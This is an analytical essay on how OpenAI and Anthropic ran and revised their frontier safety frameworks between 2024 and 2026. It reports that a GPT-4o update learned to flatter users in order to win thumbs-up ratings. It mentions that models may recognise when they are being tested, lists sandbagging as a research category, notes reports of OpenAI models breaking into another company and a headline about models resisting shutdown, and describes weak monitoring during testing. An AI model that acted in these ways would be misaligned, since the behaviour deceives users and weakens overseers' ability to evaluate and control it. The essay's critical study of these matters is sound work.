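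A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete them. He had anticipated the problem, and in April he and the company's leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

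Both accounts can be true. Even the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, and a well-prepared team can run a fixed list of tests in a week. The fallback plan was also sensible, because a bad result is easier to accept when it means launching a weaker product instead of cancelling the launch. But a week leaves little time to think about an unclear result. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the findings. A score just below a threshold might require a second round of tests with better elicitation, and the schedule left hardly any time for one. The representative himself said afterwards, "Let's not do it again", and Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

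OpenAI had also said in the framework that it would record its current ratings in a frequently updated "Scorecard", and it included a template filled with invented ratings. OpenAI never wrote that it would publish every rating, or when, though the passage reads naturally as a promise of a running public record. In practice it published findings model by model, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists GPT-4o among the releases for which it had done so. The GPT-4o system card came out in August 2024, almost three months after the launch, so the public could not use it to judge the hurried tests while the release was still in question.

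In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. Even if it did, running the catastrophic-risk tests for longer might not have helped, because none of the four categories measured how months of conversation affect a user in distress. California's November 2026 suit makes a broader charge about the company's culture. ITPro reports that the attorney general cited 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face break-in.

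### The update that flattered its users

The framework covered only catastrophic risks, and OpenAI reviewed a model's ordinary behaviour less formally. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o passed this review, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

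OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models to produce more of the kinds of answers that score well. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

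OpenAI then ran automated tests of the new version's skills, such as maths and coding, and of its personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In-house experts also talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of everyone else.

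The automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model. Some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A sycophancy test might have identified and measured the problem, but OpenAI had none in its release process, even though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

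OpenAI launched an update with favourable test results even though a few experts had doubts that they couldn't quantify. A week later, it called this "the wrong call". The results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well in the test because of that fault. The experts' judgement did not have this weakness, so it deserved more weight, although a manager would have had little to show colleagues to justify delaying a popular product over a vague impression.

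The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the later account, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. Outsiders can look for the sycophancy tests in published reports, but they have no comparable way to check that a tester's unease now stops a launch.

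The people who made the decision had the unfavourable evidence, and nothing in this account suggests that anyone hid a result. They gave that evidence too little weight because the favourable evidence came from satisfied customers. A company selling a product has good reason to trust customer satisfaction, which makes it the evidence most likely to mislead a release review.

### From months to days

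Two weeks before that update, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was cutting the time for safety tests in general, which is hard to reconcile with Held's promise of the year before. Its eight sources, who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with GPT-4, which testers had six months to examine. One current tester called the new pace "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), from Investing.com, adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

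OpenAI said in its defence that automation had made testing faster. It set out its reasoning in the new framework, published days after the report. Models that reason through a problem before answering can improve without a major new training run, so OpenAI was releasing better models more often and wanted tests that could keep up. It would run automated evaluations on every model the framework covers and decide in advance which scores suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Experts would carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things. When Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the framework.

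Much of this is reasonable. Developers have to build a test only once, and a computer can run it overnight, so cutting testing time from six months to a few days does not mean effort fell in the same proportion. Deciding in advance what counts as a worrying score also makes the result harder to explain away. But automation does not speed up human testers, who need time to invent new ways of attacking a model, and laboratory studies of biological risk, which OpenAI lists among its possible deep dives, take longer still. The withdrawn GPT-4o update, from the same month, is a direct counterexample, because the automated tests looked good and the warning came from people who had spent time with the model.

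The Financial Times also reported a complaint that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the versions it released. This matters less if the last changes are small. In the sycophancy case, however, several changes that looked harmless separately altered the model's behaviour once OpenAI combined them, and only a test of the combined version could have caught that. The case concerned how the model treated users, so it does not prove that late changes add dangerous skills. It is still a good reason to repeat at least the quick tests on the final version, which automation should make easy.

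A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that they could never really tell "what we had promised, if we had done it", because safety procedures were so compartmentalised. OpenAI's spokesperson also told Obsolete that the Safety Advisory Group had been under new leadership for two months.

### The 2025 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the first of its two thresholds, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the second, Critical, also needs them during development. Several other dangers, including nuclear weapons and sandbagging, became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not rate in the same way. The table compares some of the old and new requirements.

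| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards bring the rating down | OpenAI gives no rating and relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse |
| Versions trained for misuse | Testers use them to find the worst case | Testers tailor their methods to the access that users will have, for example by using such versions if OpenAI will release the model's files |
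| When to repeat tests | As often as needed, including when effective computing power more than doubles | When a new or updated release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the ratings, at intervals OpenAI chooses | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available |
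| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | OpenAI gives them lower priority |
| Information for the board | The board receives monthly reports and other documents without having to ask | The board's safety committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |

Persuasion is the clearest case of a weaker rule. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI argues that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that much of the problem needs solutions from society as a whole. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

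OpenAI's argument has some merit, because propaganda usually does its damage slowly and through many channels, and a laboratory test of a few conversations may predict little about an election. But the new measures serve a different purpose from the old threshold, which restricted OpenAI before it released a model. The ban on using ChatGPT for political campaigning, for example, restricts customers after release. The company's first worked example of the framework, in 2023, was a model that had to wait for safeguards because it scored High on persuasion. The same score would not trigger a wait under the 2025 rules.

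In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework's criteria limit it to specific, named dangers that somebody can measure. A danger that a company has not built a test for fails the second criterion, so the lack of a test becomes a reason not to set a threshold. OpenAI partly answers this by promising to develop tests for its Research Categories. The 2023 version went further by including "unknown unknowns" in its sample scorecard and requiring a continuing search for new dangers.

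A former employee quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* criticized the change on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. The former employee accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" and noted that its list of changes omitted this one. The point about the list is fair. OpenAI said it was giving "more detail" on how it draws out a model's capabilities, which is true but would not tell readers that it had removed a requirement.

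OpenAI has a better case on the substance. Customers who can reach a model only through OpenAI's servers usually can't retrain it however they like. To estimate what those customers might extract, testers can use a version that almost never refuses, together with the best available tools, and the new framework calls for both. The framework also requires OpenAI to reassess the risk if it plans to release the model's files or let customers fine-tune it. The worst-case version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained later in 2025 fits this rule.

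The new rule leaves a gap if a model is stolen, because a thief can retrain it for any purpose, whatever access OpenAI intended to give. A model might score just below High in ordinary tests but exceed it after training for misuse. Testers might never discover this under the new rule, in which case the model would not need the stronger security that High requires. They would have been more likely to discover it under the old rule. A footnote creates a smaller gap, because if a model stayed below High, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

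Some of the other changes are improvements, or at least mixed. The old trigger based on computing power was easy to check, but it could miss a model that became more capable through better reasoning alone. The new trigger can catch such a model, but only if someone at OpenAI judges that it might reach a threshold. OpenAI also stopped rerunning capability tests with safeguards on to prove that the safeguards work. It called that approach "flawed", with good reason, since a jailbreak can undo a refusal. Testers must now measure how well each safeguard works, which gives better evidence. But the release rule is vaguer, because "medium or below" has been replaced by a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

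OpenAI made its Critical threshold for cybersecurity stricter in 2025. Under the 2023 wording, a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, which hardly any conceivable model could do. The 2025 wording requires this only for many well-protected critical systems. Both versions also count a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, it described the test for unknown flaws, so the revision probably made that unfavourable finding easier to reach.

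OpenAI mostly loosened its rules for staff and the board. It replaced its yearly drills against business pressure with continuous attacks on its own safeguards, which are useful but don't give managers practice in handling a bad test score a week before a launch. The rush to release GPT-4o created that kind of pressure. OpenAI also dropped its promise to send the board documents without being asked, even though the directors' main difficulty in 2023 had been not knowing what to ask about.

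OpenAI made its publication promise more explicit. For major releases, it now commits to disclosing the scope of testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for release, though it may redact or summarise them. Which releases count as major is open to dispute, and OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report at about the time it made this change.

### The clause about rivals

The new framework also allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. The 2023 text had no such provision. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

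Under the conditions it sets, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

An invented example shows how a rival's weak safeguards can reduce, but not eliminate, the risk OpenAI adds by weakening its own. In it, OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers, and no other company offers an equally dangerous model. If OpenAI weakened them to stop only 40%, attackers' chance of getting help would rise from 5% to 60%. If a rival had already released a similar model whose safeguards stop only 20%, and attackers could try both models with independent chances of success, their chance of getting help from at least one would already be 81%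 (1 − 0.2 × 0.95). The same weakening by OpenAI would then raise it to 92% (1 − 0.2 × 0.4).

The rival's release has cut the effect of OpenAI's decision from 55 percentage points to 11, so OpenAI is right that its safeguards achieve less in the second case. But 11 points is still a lot when the harm is a biological attack. OpenAI would decide whether that counts as a meaningful increase while a competitor was selling a less restricted product. In this example, the weakened safeguards would also meet the condition of being more protective than the rival's. That condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards almost to that company's level.

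A company can always rewrite its framework when a competitor gets ahead, so this clause, which sets conditions and requires a public announcement, may be better than a promise that looks absolute but can later be changed. That advantage depends on OpenAI using the clause openly. However, the framework also requires the Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models, whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore count in favour of a release during that ordinary review, without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

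OpenAI knew how to set a fixed baseline, because its biology threshold measures how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. The spread of AI models since then therefore cannot make a new one look harmless. The rival clause, however, lets OpenAI take newer models into account when it sets its safeguards. That makes it weaker than the rule it replaced, though writing it down is more honest than being willing to do the same without saying so.

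### The version in force

The April 2025 framework still appears to be in force as of November 2026. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had done so. On 18 August 2026, when OpenAI already had preliminary evidence about Astra, it referred to "the current Preparedness Framework" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and promised to develop it further. Two weeks later, OpenAI formally declared that Astra had reached Critical and linked to the April 2025 framework as the basis for the decision.

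OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework, which was not a binding promise, and it did impose new controls on Astra before rewriting the framework. But because it missed the update, the company made its most serious safety decision so far under rules that it had itself described as needing more work. For Critical models, the 2025 text mainly required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The text did not describe those safeguards, so the company had to decide what counted as adequate when it already had a model to judge by that standard.

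Since then, OpenAI has changed its practice faster than its formal rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, called for structured written arguments about risk before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to "codify these practices". By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described such safety cases as a process the company had introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. Reviews at the earlier stages would address a fault in the GPT-4o process, where the serious testing came in the last week before launch.

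## Anthropic's pause pledge, its investors and its stock-market listing

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a model carelessly. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop work on any model it could not make safe. The promise was in its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023. Eight months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares on the stock market.

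### The pledge and its first revisions

Under the policy, if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The models of 2023 needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 added filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

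Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the capability threshold, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and run a follow-up test to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger. If Anthropic had finished a model in mid-2025 that crossed the threshold because it could guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a chemical weapon, and the filters had needed another eight weeks of work, the company could not have launched the model as it stood. This would have been true even if a competitor had released an equally capable model with no filters the next morning.

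Anthropic revised the policy three times before it gave up this rule. In October 2024 it stopped using tests it had specified in advance and took on a general duty to show that each model was well short of the thresholds. This change rightly made unclear results count against the model. But Anthropic also gave up something close to preregistration, and a team that chooses its tests late can choose ones the model will pass.

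Anthropic's policy page (2026) still lists four ways in which the company fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late and left basic elicitation techniques out of others. It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, and in one area it did not design its tests to establish the safety margin it had promised. The three-day delay surely harmed nobody, and few companies would have admitted to it. In two of the four cases, though, Anthropic responded by loosening the rule. It doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

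In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were more likely to lead to mass misuse than theft by one of its few employees with the necessary skills. That is plausible, but Anthropic was about to apply ASL-3 to its models for the first time, also in May, which makes its reasons for relaxing the standard harder to trust.

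### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic states that, on its own, it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make their models secure enough to stop even well-resourced thieves, but its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

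Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for what it calls "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, these are models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The table shows what Anthropic would do if it had such a model or was about to build one.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Its commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
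| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one close competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes the most likely situation, since several companies are building similar models and they rarely show each other their safeguards. Even in the first row, a delay may end for a reason unrelated to safety, because a company that pauses while others keep working will eventually lose its lead and will then no longer be obliged to pause. A model that could help create new biological weapons, but could not speed up AI research that much, triggers neither commitment.

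Anthropic would probably still hold back the invented chemical-weapons model until its filters were ready, because it says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections. But the policy no longer has a general rule forbidding release without them. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It did pause some work later that year, but this wording leaves the choice to Anthropic.

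The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given what competitors have released. This demands more of Anthropic than listing test scores, because readers can disagree with its reasoning.

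Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that an independent researcher could not judge its conclusions. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet met these conditions, though it was running pilots. When review is required, the terms are good. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see an almost complete report, and they may publish criticism of the company as long as they don't reveal its secrets. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, and by then the chief executive has already approved it.

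Anthropic has since strengthened some of these checks and weakened others, according to the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026. An independent trust that appoints most of the company's directors can now request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. However, Anthropic no longer promises to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, which is less than 4% of the approximately 5,300 it had in September. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons for the change. Other staff still get a version with few redactions. But Anthropic had said that employees who read the complete text could object if the public version hid too much, and there may now be far fewer of those employees.

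In July, Anthropic also settled an open question about the research threshold by choosing the narrower reading. A model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement. But the threshold also determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises to delay apply, so under the narrower reading both apply in fewer cases.

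Version 3.4 of the policy appears to still be in force. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* describes the policy as "updated in August", but the changes listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) seem to be the ones it had made by July.

### The case for not pausing alone

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained why it had changed its mind. The argument below draws on that announcement and the introduction to the policy.

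1. Tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold.
2. Unclear results do not persuade governments or competitors to act, and politics in Washington has moved towards competition and growth.
3. No company can put the strictest safeguards in place by itself.
4. If a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.
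5. Anthropic should therefore promise only what it can achieve alone, and press the whole industry to do the rest.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic also concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

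This kind of uncertainty is a poor reason to drop a pause, though. Under the old rule, doubt counted against the model, and Anthropic says it did add safeguards when it was unsure. Doubt does weaken the second premise, the case for asking others to stop. But the new policy has the same problem. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on recognising a highly capable model, a threshold it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". They also depend on what competitors are about to build, which Anthropic can measure even less well.

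For the third premise, Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, whose highest security standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet by defining them loosely, and it deserves credit for refusing to. But a pause pledge exists for exactly the case in which a company can build a model but cannot protect it. The old rule clearly required Anthropic to wait if the safeguards were impossible.

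The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same argument when the policy came out, saying that the world might end up less safe if Anthropic stopped while other laboratories continued.

Whether he is right depends on how the developers affect one another. Suppose three developers, one more careful than the others, are equally likely to be the first to build an extremely powerful model. The model causes a catastrophe 5% of the time if the careful developer builds it, and 20% of the time if either of the others does. If all three compete, the overall risk is 15% (⅓ × 5% + ⅔ × 20%). If the careful developer drops out, the risk rises to 20%, as Anthropic fears. But competition from the careful developer may also make the other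 two hurry and skip tests. If that raises the risk from their models to 30%, the overall risk with all three competing is about 22%, and pausing alone is safer. The two options are equally risky when the risk from their models is 27.5%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't estimate how much its own releases hurry its competitors, although its case depends on that effect being small.

A second objection is that any developer can use the same reasoning if it believes it is more careful than the others, as most probably do. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's first post on the new policy, asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic's best answer is its promise to match careful competitors. If every developer made that promise and could prove how careful it was, they could all slow down together. But if each waits for strong evidence about all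 the others, nobody has to go first, and they can keep racing without breaking a promise. Anthropic thinks the best remedy is probably for outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments, and it has drafted a federal bill.

A third objection, reported by TuttoTech, comes from observers who fear the flexible version will let risk rise gradually, with no single event to set off an alarm. A fixed rule creates a clear point at which a company has either stopped or broken its word. Without one, Anthropic could conclude in each Risk Report that its latest models are slightly more dangerous than the last ones but still acceptable. Anthropic must describe in each report how its safeguards have changed since the previous one, which could help readers spot the trend, but it does not have to stop if the trend is bad.

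thezvi also accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, and argues that this makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He does thank the company for announcing the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy and joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments, maintains that specific commitments were the wrong strategy and that aspirational goals are better.

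Anthropic's own account of the old policy is evidence against him, because the company says that having to comply with ASL-3 pushed it to develop better filters. The new policy is supposed to create similar pressure through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. One early result is encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, and it finished nearly three months early. But a team that misses a Roadmap goal only has to explain why, whereas missing the ASL-3 standard could have delayed a product.

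### The funding round and the Pentagon

Anthropic's value had risen quickly before the change. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) puts it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $350 billion that November. Investors had recently valued it at about $380 billion in the week of the new policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. That week, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was also demanding new terms for the military's use of Claude. If Anthropic refused, it could lose its Pentagon contracts or be labelled a "supply chain risk".

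None of this shows that investors or the Pentagon caused the change. The dispute with Hegseth was about uses such as autonomous weapons and surveillance, which the pause rule did not cover. Anthropic had also set at least one of the goals in the accompanying Roadmap by 19 February, the week before the ultimatum, so it did not write the whole package in response. Investors had a motive, because a company worth six times as much as a year earlier has more to lose from a pause, but City AM gives no evidence that any investor asked for the change. It does relay reports that a safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left earlier in the year partly because of changes in safety policy, but it does not say who made that claim.

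Anthropic gives competition as a reason for its decision on the pause pledge. It presents this as a concern for the world's safety, but TuttoTech reports that its executives also thought strict commitments could put the company at a disadvantage. Shareholders would have wanted the same decision for their own reasons, so we can't tell from the decision alone whose interests Anthropic had in mind.

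### Who can overrule a safety decision

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This allows them either to give up a profitable launch or to go ahead with a risky one. OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on paper, since they must disregard shareholders' interests on questions of safety.

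The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, is meant to be the stronger check. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust should have five members, with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a model whose test results alarmed the trustees, the RSP would let him and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and any release based on it. They would inform the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. This requirement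 checks the reasoning that is easiest to abuse, but Amodei and the officer presumably judge how heavily they are relying on it.

In other cases the trustees can ask for an outside review, which takes weeks, and try to persuade the directors. If that fails, they can replace directors until a majority is willing to overrule Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss him. Replacing half a board is a drastic way to delay one model, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a single release. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The RSP gives that committee no part in release decisions.

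The trust has no veto over the policy itself either. Amodei and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. If the trustees had opposed version 3.0, they could not have blocked it without replacing directors.

The seven founders hold the other large share of power through Founder LLC, a company with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". One of the founders, Amodei's sister Daniela, is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors, which Anthropic can allow because the trust's power over the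 board exempts the company from some of the stock exchange's independence rules.

This arrangement protects the company much better against its investors than against its founders. Google and Amazon receive shares without ordinary voting rights, and public shareholders can't outvote Founder LLC, so investors who want faster growth can't vote out a cautious management. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which gives them less personal reason to try to raise the share price. But if the founders themselves want faster growth, the trust has to act against the people who run the company, hold most of the ordinary votes and may have the staff's support.

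When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. That answer is reassuring for investors, but less so for anyone who hopes the trust could stop a dangerous launch.

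### What Anthropic told its future shareholders

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent US regulators a confidential draft of its share prospectus, and published it on 26 October. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gave the reported listing date as 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported that the company might raise about $100 billion at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

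Anthropic warns shareholders that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when that reduces the value of their shares in the near term. It also says that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. Companies list every risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such a warning is weak evidence that Anthropic would give up a launch. The warning may still help Anthropic if a shareholder sues over a delayed model, because the shareholder will have to explain why it was not enough.

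Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus how little its tests can establish. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company says it regularly has to make a judgement call about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will identify every capability it ought to restrict. Models may recognise that they are being tested, which Anthropic calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If it discovers a dangerous ability only after launch, it may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also concedes that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them. This last admission is awkward because Anthropic chooses its own launch dates and could solve the problem by launching later.

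Anthropic says much less about what safety costs. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which relied on a draft seen by Reuters, reports that the company calls the work "resource-intensive", considers its returns unclear and gives no total for its cost. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. One week cannot show a trend, and computing power leaves out salaries and lost sales. Without a regular figure, shareholders and the public cannot see whether spending on safety falls when money is tight. Anthropic told investors in the same draft that its revenue depends on launching new models, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*.

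Anthropic warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the public-benefit duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. A lower price would be fair for a company that might put safety first, and buyers who pay full price may be assuming that it will seldom do so.

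thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. By his account, the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does, which is the argument of version 3.0 again.

Anthropic's largest bills will make slowing down harder, because many of its computing costs are fixed while its customers mostly pay for what they use. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud contracts at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of them. That averages roughly $45–64 billion a year, whether or not a new model is ready to sell.

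Anthropic can still afford to wait for a while. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay those contracts for two to three years at the average rate with no other costs and no income. thezvi estimates its computing commitments at closer to $800 billion. Spread over the same period, that would make the cash last only one to two years. But a delayed launch does not stop sales of existing models, which brought in $16.8 billion between July and September. A safety delay of a few months would hurt Anthropic's growth and probably its share price, but on these figures it would not threaten the company's survival.

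## Warnings overruled and releases stopped in 2026

Months before OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees told The New York Times, in a report that DT Next republished, that the company added no security measures in response. They said staff had raised similar concerns for months, and OpenAI had either dismissed them or acted too slowly.

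The reporters saw the messages, so this exchange is better documented than most complaints from inside AI companies. But the employees spoke anonymously, and The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and has slowed some of its development. He also conceded "a need to move faster". In the reply as The Times reports it, he did not dispute what the executives wrote.

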